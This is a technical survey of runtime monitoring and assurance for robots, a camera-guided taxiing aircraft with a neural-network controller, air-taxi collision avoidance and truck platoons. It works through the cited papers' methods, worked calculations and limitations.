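A monitor that can refuse an action has to sit between the program that requests it and the program that carries it out. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) added this ability to the tool that generated the rover's monitors. In its simulated robot, separate programs control the wheeled base and the arm. Neither program has complete information about the other, so the monitor enforces three rules across both. The robot may start driving only with its arm folded or in a carrying position, and while it drives, the monitor refuses new arm movements and requests to open the gripper.

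In one scenario, the robot has to carry a box five metres, and after two metres it receives a request to open its gripper. Without the monitor it drops the box, but with the monitor the gripper stays closed and the robot keeps driving. In the other scenario, the monitor blocks an arm movement, again without interrupting the drive. Blocking a single action is more precise than an emergency stop. But both scenarios began with the arm in a permitted position, so they did not test whether the monitor would stop the robot from driving with its arm extended.

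The monitor can reject a request before the controller accepts it, but it must send a proper rejection or the requesting program will keep waiting. After acceptance, the monitor has to request cancellation. Blocking progress messages at that stage would hide the action from the requesting program without stopping it.

Enforcement also takes more time than observation. Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the delay using short arithmetic tasks across 7,600 combinations of settings and found a median slowdown of 6.52 times. The largest run, with 400 tasks, went from 0.877 to 8.766 seconds. The monitor approved everything without evaluating any rule, so real rules would add to the delay. For a robot, the absolute delay is more informative than the ratio. It was roughly 5 to 17 milliseconds per task, which hardly matters for a five-metre drive but could matter for many rapid actions.

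Stopping the whole robot is simpler, and engineers can prove more about it. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a small safety agent that stops a nuclear inspection robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. They proved that the agent always responds and that its stop command overrides the navigation software. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which they moved during the run, the robot stopped every time.

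The proof is weaker than the requirement, which is for the robot to stop "immediately". The verification tool could not express deadlines, so the proof establishes only that the agent eventually believes the robot has stopped. The agent adds that belief after sending the command, much as the rover's monitor relied on a command instead of a movement. At 1 metre per second, a robot covers 5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second, so the missing deadline is the most important part of the requirement. The agent and the navigation software shared a laser scanner and a computer, though a final version is meant to separate them. Benjumea and colleagues also warn that the robot might stop beside something hazardous.

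### Which faults explain the violation

Choosing a better response than stopping usually requires some idea of what went wrong. Engineers can get this by working down the fault tree from the hazard to its possible causes. *BFL* (2022), a logic for querying fault trees, supports reasoning from causes to hazard as well as from hazard to causes. One algorithm checks whether a formula is true for a given set of failures, and another lists every combination of failures that makes it true. In the kerb tree, 7 of the 16 combinations produce the hazard.

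Observations can narrow the list. Model-based diagnosis starts from a logical description of the system, including how its components behave when they are not faulty. It then searches for the smallest sets of faults that are consistent with the observations. Because these sets account for everything unusual, they can include faults that have nothing to do with the violated property, and those could trigger the wrong recovery.

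In *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2026) developed a method that keeps only the faults relevant to a violation. In one example, three generators supply three electrical distribution points, called buses, through circuit breakers. The monitored property is that bus 1 works whenever generator 1 or 2 is on. Generator 1 is on, generator 2 is off as commanded, and bus 1 is not working. A sensor also shows that generator 2's breaker is open, although it was commanded to close. Standard diagnosis reports that both generators' breakers are stuck. Generator 2's breaker is stuck, but this made no difference because the generator was off, so the only relevant fault is generator 1's breaker.

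The test for relevance is counterfactual, meaning that it considers what would have happened otherwise:

1. Take a set of faults that is consistent with the observations.
2. Remove some of the faults, and drop any observations that contradict the change.
3. If the remaining description is consistent and the violation still follows from it, the removed faults were irrelevant.

Removing the fault in generator 2's breaker means dropping the observation that the breaker was open. Bus 1 still has no power without the fault, so the fault was irrelevant to the outage. If generator 1's breaker had worked, bus 1 would have had power.

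Bozzano and colleagues give two algorithms that do the slow part in advance. Both compile the test into a binary decision diagram, a graph that represents a logical formula as a series of yes/no choices, with placeholders for the observations. During operation, the software fills in the observations and reads off the diagnoses. The first algorithm lists the fault sets consistent with the observations and then prunes each one. A lemma shows that only the largest sets need checking. The second algorithm builds the consistency test into the diagram, so it doesn't need the list.

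The researchers tested both algorithms on models of generator systems and household circuits, with between 10% and 100% of the state variables observable. Preparing the diagram took between 0.26 seconds and about 21 minutes, not counting the time to build the underlying system description. Each diagnosis then took at most 0.04 seconds, and the second algorithm was faster. The method removed irrelevant faults from between 24% and 80% of the standard diagnoses, depending on the circuit, and removed as many as nine from a single diagnosis.

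These times are short enough for use during operation, as long as the system description stays the same. A robot that reconfigures itself would need a new diagram. The method also cannot yet represent time, so it would need further work to handle the rover's 10-second limit.

Two assumptions further limit the method: the property must hold when there are no faults, and adding a fault must never restore it. The generator system may be an exception to the second. A bus fails if it receives power from two sources, so a breaker stuck closed could cause a violation that a second fault, a dead generator, would undo. When the second assumption fails, the method misses explanations that depend on a fault being absent.

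### When an event cannot be observed

The delivery robot's safety rule treats a missing report as a refusal. The same rule would immobilise the rover, because its monitor reports "unknown" during most of a normal mission. The lack of an alarm cannot serve as a runtime certificate, because the rover's monitor checks for evidence of a hazard and a certificate requires evidence that the hazard is absent. Cardoso and colleagues avoid the problem of unobservable events by assuming that every event in the tree can eventually be observed.

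Lecture notes titled *Runtime Verification* (2026) treat inconclusive verdicts as an inherent limit of monitoring, since a monitor has only part of the evidence and only the execution so far. Assumptions about the system can fill some of the gaps. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) describes monitors that combine incomplete observations with a model of how the system behaves over time. In experiments, the assumptions led to earlier verdicts and allowed monitoring of properties involving unobservable events. The safety case must then justify these assumptions, because the verdicts depend on them. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, build monitors that check only part of a property that no monitor could check completely.

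Bozzano and colleagues' method can diagnose faults that no sensor detects directly, but only after the observations prove a violation. In another of their examples, an emergency light must always be on, and the only sensor detects whether the room is dark. If the room is dark, the light must be off and the diagnosis can begin. If other lamps are lighting the room, nobody can tell whether the emergency light has failed, and the method returns nothing.

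### When several explanations remain

The same room has three ordinary lamps on one switch, and the property requires the first two to be on whenever the switch is. If all three are off, the relevant faults are faults in the switch, the first lamp and the second lamp. The method lists these faults without ranking them, though Bozzano and colleagues suggest adding probabilities. One way is to turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, which the section on automated parking covers.

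A recovery program also cannot assume that repairing one fault on the list will restore the property, even if that fault alone is enough to explain the violation. If the first two lamps are off and the third is on, both of the first two must be broken, and either failure is enough to violate the property. Replacing only one therefore leaves the property violated. When the explanations call for different repairs, Rushby's approach of testing each response against all of them still applies.

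For the rover, the hardest distinction is between a fault and an attack. Cardoso and colleagues suggest a separate monitor for each, so that each can trigger its own recovery. But a software error could change the destination between the control program and the planner, just as an attack could. Cardoso and colleagues accept a point from earlier work on unmanned aircraft, that events observed during operation cannot by themselves identify an attack. The label on a branch is better treated as a suspicion, and the first response should be safe whether the cause is a fault or an attack.

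### When the tree omits a cause

Cardoso and colleagues removed the rover's battery from their tree because the simulation had no battery model. If a flat battery stranded the rover in the radiation, no branch would match. A gap in a system description used for diagnosis can be more misleading, because it can lead to a wrong diagnosis. The description of the lit room includes broken lamps and a broken switch, but not a power cut. If the power failed, the method would identify the emergency light as faulty, and a technician would replace a working lamp.

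In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy by rebuilding the attack branches while the system is in use. Their software checks which programs and libraries a drone's control system is running, searches public databases for known vulnerabilities in them, and attaches the matching attacks to a fault tree that experts wrote by hand. In a laboratory test, it found 77 relevant vulnerabilities and produced a tree of 1,845 nodes for the hazard of injuring someone. They deliberately included a broad text search that can return false matches, so some branches may describe attacks that could not happen.

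A complete run took about 15 minutes, mostly to search the database and list the software. That is fast enough for a daily database update but too slow to approve a manoeuvre. After a reconfiguration, the drone would have to wait or fly with an outdated tree. Safety experts at a workshop on the method pointed out that many successful attacks never reach a public database. Someone has to add those by hand, along with any physical fault that the original tree omitted.

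## Aircraft taxiing by camera: monitors that hand control to a fallback

The robots' monitors checked events against rules that people had written down. A neural network that steers an aircraft is harder to check, because nobody wrote the rule that turns its camera image into a position. Engineers can still let it steer if a monitor can hand control to a simpler fallback in time. Researchers at NASA, Collins Aerospace and elsewhere have worked on this for one task, keeping an unmanned aircraft on the runway centreline while it taxis.

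A camera on the wing films the runway. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error (the sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's). A conventional controller converts both estimates into steering commands. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes one such network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. DO-178C, the successor to the DO-178B software guidelines, calls for evidence that software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) points out that engineers cannot trace anything in such a network's code back to a requirement.

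### From the network to the brakes

Runtime assurance combines a monitor with an automatic response. ASTM International, a standards organisation, describes the usual architecture in its standard F3269. For the taxiing aircraft, it works as follows:

1. The untrusted controller, here the neural network with its steering software, issues commands.
2. A safety monitor reads the network's inputs and outputs and the state of the aircraft, and checks them against limits.
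3. While the checks pass, the decision logic sends the network's commands to the aircraft. When a check fails, it disconnects the network.
4. A trusted recovery function takes over. It can be as simple as braking, as long as engineers have verified it.

The network can then make mistakes without endangering the aircraft, as long as the other three parts work. As with the delivery robot, each round of passed checks amounts to a short-lived certificate for the network to keep steering, and the recovery function is the fallback. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), which gives preliminary recommendations for NASA, adds two conditions. The monitor needs trustworthy inputs, and the independence that Goodloe wanted for monitors should extend to the recovery function. In thick fog, a monitor that relied on the same camera would probably fail both conditions.

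### When the switch comes too late

A recovery function works only while recovery is still possible. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that the monitor detect violations before they happen and that engineers verify the recovery function from every state in which the monitor might invoke it.

For braking, a short calculation gives the limit. Suppose the aircraft is drifting towards the edge of the runway on a constant heading at speed v, and would reach the edge in T seconds. The system takes d seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the aircraft at a rate a. The aircraft travels vd + v²/2a before it stops, and it has a distance of vT available. Dividing by v gives the condition for stopping in time:

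d + v/(2a) < T

With invented values of 0.5 seconds for d and 2 m/s² for a, an aircraft moving at 10 metres per second needs 3 seconds. If it drifts 15 centimetres sideways for every metre it travels (a heading error of about 9 degrees), the monitor has to raise the alarm at least 4.5 metres from the edge. At 5 metres per second, 1.75 seconds and 1.3 metres are enough. Any error in the measured position increases the margins needed.

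The monitor should therefore check where the aircraft would stop as well as where it is now. Cofer's demonstration at Collins Aerospace did this and chose between normal, slow and halt commands. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, gives the position estimates time to improve, and avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

### Estimating the safe region with SYSAI

In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu (2022) used a statistical tool called SYSAI to find the conditions in which a centreline-tracking network performs safely. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading in a flight simulator. Each run took about three minutes because the simulator worked in real time, so they could not try every combination. SYSAI fits a statistical model to the completed runs and uses it to predict the largest cross-track error for untried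 combinations. It then chooses the next run that should be most informative, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe starts.

Almost no runs succeeded with a permitted error of 30 feet, about half succeeded at 40 feet, and all succeeded at 50. Runs that started left of the centreline did much better than those that started right of it, which could indicate a problem with the training images, the camera position or the controller. For the 40-foot limit, SYSAI traced the boundary of the safe starting positions and headings, and the monitor uses a simple approximation of that boundary, such as an ellipse.

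Forty feet is about 12 metres, so on a runway 30 metres wide, an aircraft could come within 3 metres of the edge in a run that counts as a success. Asaadi and colleagues used a limit of 2 metres, which their industrial partners had obtained from professional pilots. The "safe region" is therefore safe only for a given limit, which somebody has to justify for each runway.

The success rate also depended on the time of day. With the 40-foot limit, it was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The developers had trained the network on images from 9 a.m. Earlier images were darker, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, put the drop in success rate at about 2 p.m., but their rule allows the system to operate until 2:30, and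 they do not explain the extra half-hour.

### What the monitor checks and what happens next

A monitoring program called R2U2 checks the resulting rules while the aircraft taxis, using signals it reads once per second. The following are typical of the more than 25 rules that He and Schumann list.

| Rule | Source of the signal |
|---|---|
| The starting position and heading lie inside the safe region | Navigation system |
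| The aircraft does not stay near the right edge while pointing right for too long | Neural network |
| The local time is between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. | Aircraft clock |
| The image is neither too dark, too bright nor too fuzzy | Camera image |
| No dirt covers a sensitive part of the image for long | Camera image |

If the active network no longer meets the requirements, R2U2 checks whether another network suits the conditions. If none does, it switches to a verified fallback. He et al. suggest several fallbacks, including dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and direction, and stopping and contacting a remote operator.

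A second network might help when there is dirt on the lens. SYSAI simulated a dark patch at different places in the image. Most places made little difference, but patches near the horizon or the front wheel could cause failure. The first network performed better overall, but the second was less sensitive to dirt, so the rule switches to the second only when dirt covers one of the first network's weak spots. An earlier conference version by He and Schumann (2023) also gives a rule for fuzzy images. It switches only if the fuzziness has lasted 10 seconds and the second network has been inactive for 20, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

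A second network is not a trusted recovery function, however. He and Schumann say the monitor provides assurance that the replacement will perform safely. But this assurance comes from simulated runs, and both networks may fail on images unlike those in the runs.

The delays in the rules need checking too. One example rule lets the aircraft point towards the nearer edge for up to 10 seconds before the alarm. At 5 metres per second and a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft would move 8.7 metres closer to the edge in that time. The rule is useful only if its distance threshold leaves enough room for that movement and for stopping. He and Schumann don't publish the threshold. Their results concern the networks' performance, and they report no runs in which the monitor switched control.

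### Checking the position independently

The rule about the runway edge has another weakness, because it relies on a cross-track error estimated by the network that the monitor is supposed to check. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline, the rule passes. To improve the monitor, He and Schumann added a navigation signal, such as GPS, but most of their rules about position still use the network's estimates.

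Asaadi and colleagues took a network trained in clear weather and tested it in simulation under cloud at 12:15 p.m. When the aircraft was more than 2 metres from the centreline, the network's estimate showed this in only 1% of cases, compared with 20% in clear weather at 11:45 a.m. A monitor that applied the 2-metre limit to those estimates would have missed most of the violations.

Cofer's architecture estimates the position in three other ways. The preferred monitor calculates it from GPS velocity. A conventional vision program detects the centreline and can correct the GPS estimate. When neither is available, an inertial monitor estimates the position from measured acceleration. Software selects the estimate with the highest confidence. In one demonstration at 4 p.m., Cofer's team deliberately ran a network trained only on morning images, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft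 safe. The slides give examples like this one but no rates of missed or unnecessary interventions.

### Attaching a confidence value to a claim

Asaadi and colleagues instead connected the monitor directly to the assurance case. The claim is that the aircraft's true position is less than 2 metres from the centreline. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) deals with confidence in the network's estimate, but even with an accurate estimate, the aircraft can stray if the controller steers badly. The 2020 method therefore covers the whole system, including how the aircraft responds to steering.

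It uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a Bayesian network repeated for successive moments. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the width of the runway into nine strips. Use the camera image, the neural network's estimates and a detector for unusual images to calculate the probability that the aircraft is in each strip.
2. Add the probabilities of the seven strips that lie within 2 metres of the centreline. The total is the confidence in the claim.
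3. Project the probabilities forward in six steps of 0.33 seconds.
4. If the probability of being outside the 2-metre limit reaches 30%, treat the claim as no longer established.

In one test scene, the confidence was about 95%. During taxiing, software combined the confidence with a simple model of the risk of leaving the runway and commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. The 30% threshold came from engineering judgement, as a compromise between the risk of leaving the runway and stopping too often.

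The researchers chose a forecast of about 2 seconds because the aircraft would take that long to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. With the braking values used earlier, 2 seconds would be enough at 5 metres per second but not at 10. The length of the forecast therefore has to suit the aircraft's speed and brakes as well as the width of the runway.

In the cloudy test, the Bayesian network detected 99% of the violations, but it rejected the claim in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit. In the clear test at 11:45, it detected 80% of the violations. It made no errors in three morning tests of a different network, trained on afternoon images. These results are much better than the neural network's own, but the Bayesian network depends on the same camera, so a blocked lens could affect both. Asaadi and colleagues included the detector for unusual images partly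 for this reason. They left verifying the Bayesian network's software for later.

The confidence value changes during taxiing, but the written argument does not. Asaadi and colleagues propose that people revise the argument between missions, because its main purpose is to convince people. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2020) presents the wider framework, in which the assurance case develops along with the system.

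*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives an invented example of such a revision. The mechanism that disconnects the camera network worked in 24 of 32 tests, so they estimate its reliability at 0.75. The operator then lets the network steer for longer before disconnecting it, so that aircraft clear the runway sooner. Judged by the original requirement, the mechanism now fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations. Combining the tests with these operations gives 30 successes in 42, or 0.71. The estimated probability of leaving the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, partly because the data also suggest that markings are obscured more often.

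That increase stays within the same risk category. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000 and exceeds the approved level, even though no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening "practical drift". Their method depends on counting failures against the original requirement. If the operator changed the definition of a failure along with the mechanism, the drift would disappear from the data.

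### Who certifies the monitor

Runtime assurance moves much of the burden of proof from the neural network to the monitor, the decision logic and the recovery function. Brat and Pai recommend assuring the monitor to a level that matches the worst outcome it is meant to prevent, and that is at least as high as the level of the system it monitors. The applicant and the regulator would then decide together whether the evidence is sufficient.

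Sources disagree about how much a monitor reduces the need for assurance of the system it monitors. ASTM's standard promotes runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through traditional development assurance. Brat and Pai would still require assurance of the monitored system, as a second line of defence. This is safer if the monitor has a gap, but developers still face the original problem of producing evidence about the network.

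*Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* (Torens, Nagarajan et al., 2024) examines how a monitor could meet DO-178C. Its example is a collision-avoidance system for air taxis. Nearby aircraft broadcast their positions, but the broadcasts can be wrong or faked. The system may therefore manoeuvre automatically only if a second sensor has confirmed the positions, and the monitor checks that this has happened.

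The researchers write the monitor in RTLola, a formal language in which equations turn streams of incoming data into new streams and alarms. For example, one equation counts the position reports from the last 10 seconds, and the monitor raises an alarm if there are none. The compiler rejects circular definitions, calculates how much memory the monitor needs and sets the order of the calculations. It then generates readable code in the programming language Rust, with comments linking each part to the specification.

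Torens and colleagues discuss 16 certification objectives. The formal language helps make the detailed requirements accurate and consistent, and requirement numbers carried through to the code help engineers trace them to the original requirements. They say automatic compilation ensures six of the objectives, including that the code complies with the detailed requirements. But a compiler can introduce errors, and the researchers left its formal qualification for future work. Until it is qualified, people have to review and test the generated code in the usual way. The study offers a plausible plan for certification, but no authority has certified the monitor based on it.

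The published example also shows why that review matters. One requirement is that the error in another aircraft's bearing must not exceed 0.8 degrees at distances over 14 nautical miles. The specification is precise but, like Goodloe's five-metre rule, wrong. It raises the alarm when the error is 0.8 degrees or less, so the alarm would respond to small errors and ignore large ones. A sample of the generated code also contains a different formula from the specification. These may be slips in examples shortened for print, but the compiler's checks for circularity, memory and order would not detect an inverted comparison.

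### The decision logic and the new European rules

Torens and colleagues cover only the monitor and leave the decision logic for future work. They give no detailed reason, but the monitor is easier to isolate. An aviation standard already lists the conditions for confirming a broadcast position, so engineers can check the monitor against that list. The decision logic has to choose a response that is safe for the whole aircraft, which the display reset on Flight 903 was not.

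Their example also involves a simpler decision than taxiing does. If the monitor cannot confirm a position, the system can withhold a warning or offer only vertical or only horizontal manoeuvres. The pilot keeps flying, so the system does not need a separate recovery function, as it would on a taxiing aircraft without a pilot. Cofer's team went further and used formal specifications to generate the software that selects the monitor and the response, with a proof that the software matches the specifications. The proof covers the software's logic, but engineers still have to show that the specified response works with the real brakes and runway.

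European regulators have started to turn their guidance on AI into rules. He and Schumann based their analysis on 2021 guidance for the lowest level of AI in aviation. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them, and the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 applying the framework to specific areas of aviation. An aircraft that taxis with no pilot doesn't fit easily into either category. Its developers would probably still have to agree with the regulator, case by case, on what evidence the monitor and the decision logic need.

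## Truck platoons: certificates with conditions checked on the road

A taxiing aircraft's neural network, monitor and brakes all belong to one vehicle, so its developer can test them together. Testing is harder when two trucks from different makers meet on a motorway and one follows the other closely. The following truck's safety depends partly on the lead truck's speed sensor, and the following truck's maker cannot test it with every truck it might follow.

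Trucks in a platoon drive in a convoy, linked by radio, with gaps too short for a human driver to react in time. The short gaps reduce air resistance. *Location-aware Verification for Autonomous Truck Platooning Based on Blockchain and Zero-knowledge Proof* (2023) cites a Japanese estimate that a gap of 4.7 metres at 80 km/h cuts fuel use by 15%.

*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) works through an example of a two-truck platoon. A human drives the leader, and software controls the follower's speed. The safety argument uses Conditional Safety Certificates, or ConSerts, which Schneider and Trapp described in a 2013 journal article. Each maker has its certificate approved in advance with some conditions left open, and software checks whether those conditions are met when the trucks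 meet on the road.

### Guarantees, demands and runtime evidence

A ConSert is a set of if-then statements that a system stores in machine-readable form. A guarantee is a safety property that the system can offer, such as "the reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high". A demand is a safety property that some other system has to guarantee. Runtime evidence has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere: it is any check during operation that gives a yes or a no. AND and OR gates connect the demands and the evidence to each guarantee. The follower's best guarantee, a safe distance with a small gap, holds if three conditions are all true:

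- The leader guarantees that its reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high (a demand).
- The radio delay is below 300 milliseconds (runtime evidence).
- The follower's measurement of its own speed is working (runtime evidence).

A second guarantee allows a medium gap and requires only that the leader's speed be at most 4 km/h too high. If neither guarantee holds, the certificate falls back to "no safe platooning possible".

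In *WAP*, a conference paper first published in 2015, Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021) want safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies to issue these certificates after a strict manual check of the safety argument. The experts approve only the if-then statement, because nobody can know in advance whether its conditions will be true. As in Rushby's scheme, monitors check the argument's assumptions later, but here another company's product has to satisfy some of them.

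### How far apart the trucks must be

Reich and colleagues take their definition of a safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye published in 2017. With slightly shorter symbols, the formula is:

d = [v_F ρ + ½ a_F ρ² + (v_F + ρ a_F)² / (2 b_F) − v_L² / (2 b_L)]₊

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Safe distance between the trucks | To be calculated |
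| v_F, v_L | Speeds of the follower and the leader | 20 m/s each |
| ρ | Follower's reaction time | 0.2 s or 1.0 s |
| a_F | Follower's greatest acceleration while it has yet to react | 1 m/s² |
| b_F | Braking that the follower achieves at the least | 5 m/s² |
| b_L | Hardest braking of which the leader is capable | 7 m/s² |

The first three terms give the follower's stopping distance. The follower keeps its present speed or even accelerates during the reaction time, and then brakes weakly. The last term subtracts the distance the leader covers while braking hard. The small plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula omits the reaction time of the leader's driver because the speeds and the gap stay the same until that driver brakes.

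With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the terms are 4.0 + 0.02 + 40.8 − 28.6, and the safe distance is about 16.3 metres. With 1.0 seconds they are 20 + 0.5 + 44.1 − 28.6, or about 36.0 metres. A gap of 20 metres is therefore permitted in the first case but not the second. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds roughly 2.4 metres to the safe distance, which reaches 20 metres at about 0.35 seconds.

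A fast reaction alone is not enough for very short gaps. With these brakes, even a follower that reacted instantly would need 11.4 metres at 20 m/s and 14.1 metres at 80 km/h, because the leader can stop in a shorter distance. A gap of 4.7 metres would require evidence that the follower can brake about as hard as the leader. The calculated distance includes no margin, so in the worst case the trucks stop bumper to bumper.

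### From the safety case to the on-board model

The conditions in a ConSert come from an ordinary safety analysis, which Reich and colleagues carry out for the platoon as a whole. A distance between two trucks is not a property of either truck, so neither maker could analyse it alone. The analysis has four steps:

1. The hazard analysis identifies the hazard, a gap shorter than the safe distance. Reich and colleagues assign it the strictest of the four risk levels in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures of electronic systems.
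2. A functional network shows which services depend on which. For example, platoon driving needs the follower's braking distance, and calculating that distance needs the follower's speed.
3. Component fault trees trace how each service can fail. Each service has its own small tree, so engineers can later divide the analysis between the trucks. One failure is a calculated braking distance that is too low.
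4. The safety concept sets a requirement for each of the four terms in the formula, and a fifth for the error in keeping the chosen distance. Engineers meet each requirement by assuming the worst case or by measuring the quantity during operation.

Worst-case assumptions are simple but require trucks to keep longer distances. Reich and colleagues suggest 9.81 m/s², the acceleration of gravity, as an upper limit on the leader's braking, and justify it with an argument from physics. In the illustration, this would increase the safe distance from 16.3 to 24.4 metres on every trip, although most leaders cannot brake that hard. Measurement avoids the extra distance, but the monitor must then meet the same strict standard that applies to the hazard it controls. The published safety concept monitors both trucks' speeds and starts with worst-case assumptions for everything else. It then splits the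 reaction time, keeping a worst case for the follower's computing time and measuring the radio delay.

Next, the engineers assign each measure to a truck. The follower has overall responsibility for safety because it is the only vehicle that can make the platoon safe if the radio link fails. The leader supplies its own speed, which its internal sensors measure much better than the follower could from behind. Reich and colleagues advise minimizing such exchanges, because every service one truck provides to the other needs an interface that the makers agree on.

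The complete set of claims, arguments, analyses and demands is the design-time form of a Digital Dependability Identity (DDI). It's far too large to evaluate on the road, so the truck carries a runtime DDI that contains only the guarantees, the demands, the runtime evidence and the logic that connects them. The fault trees and test results stay with the maker, which also protects trade secrets.

### Matching one truck's guarantees to the other's demands

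*Overture*, the introduction to a 2022 handbook from Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute behind much of this work, distinguishes two checks. At composition time, software checks whether the certificates fit together in principle. At evaluation time, it checks which guarantees currently hold, and it repeats this check throughout the journey.

A guarantee satisfies a demand only if both concern the same type of service and the same property. For numerical properties, the software also checks that the guaranteed range lies inside the accepted range. For example, if the leader guarantees a speed error between 0 and 2 km/h, it satisfies a follower that accepts 0 to 4 km/h, but a guarantee of 0 to 4 km/h would not satisfy a follower that accepts only 0 to 2 km/h.

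For some properties the comparison has to run in the opposite direction, so that the guaranteed range contains the demanded one. The handbook's main example is a robot that shares a workbench with a person. Suppose the robot needs 0.5 seconds to stop, and a laser scanner can guarantee that nobody will reach the robot for 0.8 seconds. Engineers declare the direction for each property, and a wrong declaration would invert the check, much like the inverted comparison in the air-taxi monitor.

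Both makers must also mean the same thing by "speed error". Fraunhofer IESE expects standards organisations to define such terms for each industry. Without shared definitions, two trucks that could safely form a platoon would fail to match, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. If the makers used the same term to mean different things, the trucks might match when they should not.

Evaluation starts with the systems that depend on no others. The leader checks its own sensors and sends the follower its best current guarantee, and the follower combines this with its own evidence. To prevent one bad reading from ending the platoon, the handbook's software takes a majority vote over recent readings. With three readings in the vote and ten readings per second, however, the software can take 0.2 seconds to register a lost link. If the leader brakes hard in that interval, the follower's effective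 reaction time could be 0.4 seconds instead of 0.2, and the safe distance would be 21.1 metres. Designers therefore have to include the vote's delay in ρ.

### Losing a sensor or the radio link

The leader measures its speed with the wheel-speed sensors of its stability control and also calculates it from engine speed. If both methods work, it guarantees an error of at most 2 km/h. If the wheel sensors fail, it can still guarantee an error of at most 4 km/h. The error matters because a leader that is slower than reported can stop in a shorter distance than the follower expects.

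The last column of the table applies the formula to a reported speed of 20 m/s and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, assuming the leader's true speed is lower by the full permitted error.

| Situation | Leader's guarantee | Follower's guarantee | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | At most 2 km/h too high | Small gap | 17.8 m |
| The leader's wheel-speed sensors fail | At most 4 km/h too high | Medium gap | 19.3 m |
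| The leader cannot guarantee its speed | None | No safe platooning | None |
| The radio delay reaches 300 ms | Any | No safe platooning | None |
| The follower's own speed measurement fails | Any | No safe platooning | None |

At a gap of 18 metres, a fault in the leader's wheel sensors requires the follower to drop back slightly, but the platoon can continue, whereas a single yes-or-no rule would have ended the platoon.

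A lost radio link is more serious. Suppose the follower, now using only its own sensors, needs 1.0 seconds to react. If the trucks were 16.3 metres apart, they now need to be 36.0 metres apart. A follower that slows at 1 m/s² behind a leader at constant speed takes about 3 seconds to restore a safe distance, partly by widening the gap and partly because a slower truck needs less room. If the leader brakes hard during those seconds, the trucks may collide. The guarantee correctly lapses when the link is lost, but the certificate does not cover the transition. As with an aircraft near the edge of the runway, the response has to begin while there is still room for it. The follower could start to drop back when the delay approaches 300 milliseconds, or keep some extra distance all the time, which would reduce the fuel saving.

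### Variants that nobody foresaw

ConSerts let a system assume the worst case for its present situation instead of the worst case across all situations, but only if engineers foresaw that situation and wrote a variant for it. For example, if the lead truck's engine-based calculation fails while its wheel sensors still work, the truck can offer a guarantee only if its maker wrote one for that combination, and otherwise the platoon ends unnecessarily.

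A missing condition is more dangerous than a missing variant. Reich and colleagues note that a truck's mass changes greatly with its load, yet the follower's certificate has no condition on mass, because a worst-case assumption covers braking. If the engineers assumed braking of 5 m/s² and an unusually heavy load reduces the follower's to 4 m/s², the safe distance at a reaction time of 0.2 seconds rises from 16.3 to 26.5 metres, but every condition in the certificate would still be true. The example also covers only the distance between two trucks, so its certificates don't address a car cutting in between them.

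Some conditions depend on both trucks, so Schneider and colleagues allow ConSerts to include runtime evidence that several systems must produce together. One example might be evidence that the trucks' clocks agree, which the follower may need to measure the radio delay. Makers need a common standard for this shared evidence, but each can design evidence from its own sensors almost freely.

### Relying on another maker's claims

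The follower's maker certifies its truck on the condition that the leader's guarantee is true, but the follower cannot verify the analysis behind that guarantee. A digital signature can prove who sent the guarantee. *PoF* (2021), which proposes a way to check that a truck is following a platoon, describes how vehicle radio standards give each vehicle a digital certificate as proof of identity. The certificate does not prove that the vehicle is where it appears to be, so the proposal adds a physical check. Proving identity and position still does not show that a speed sensor is as accurate as its maker claims. The follower could compare the reported speed with its own radar readings, which might expose a large error but probably not one of 3 km/h.

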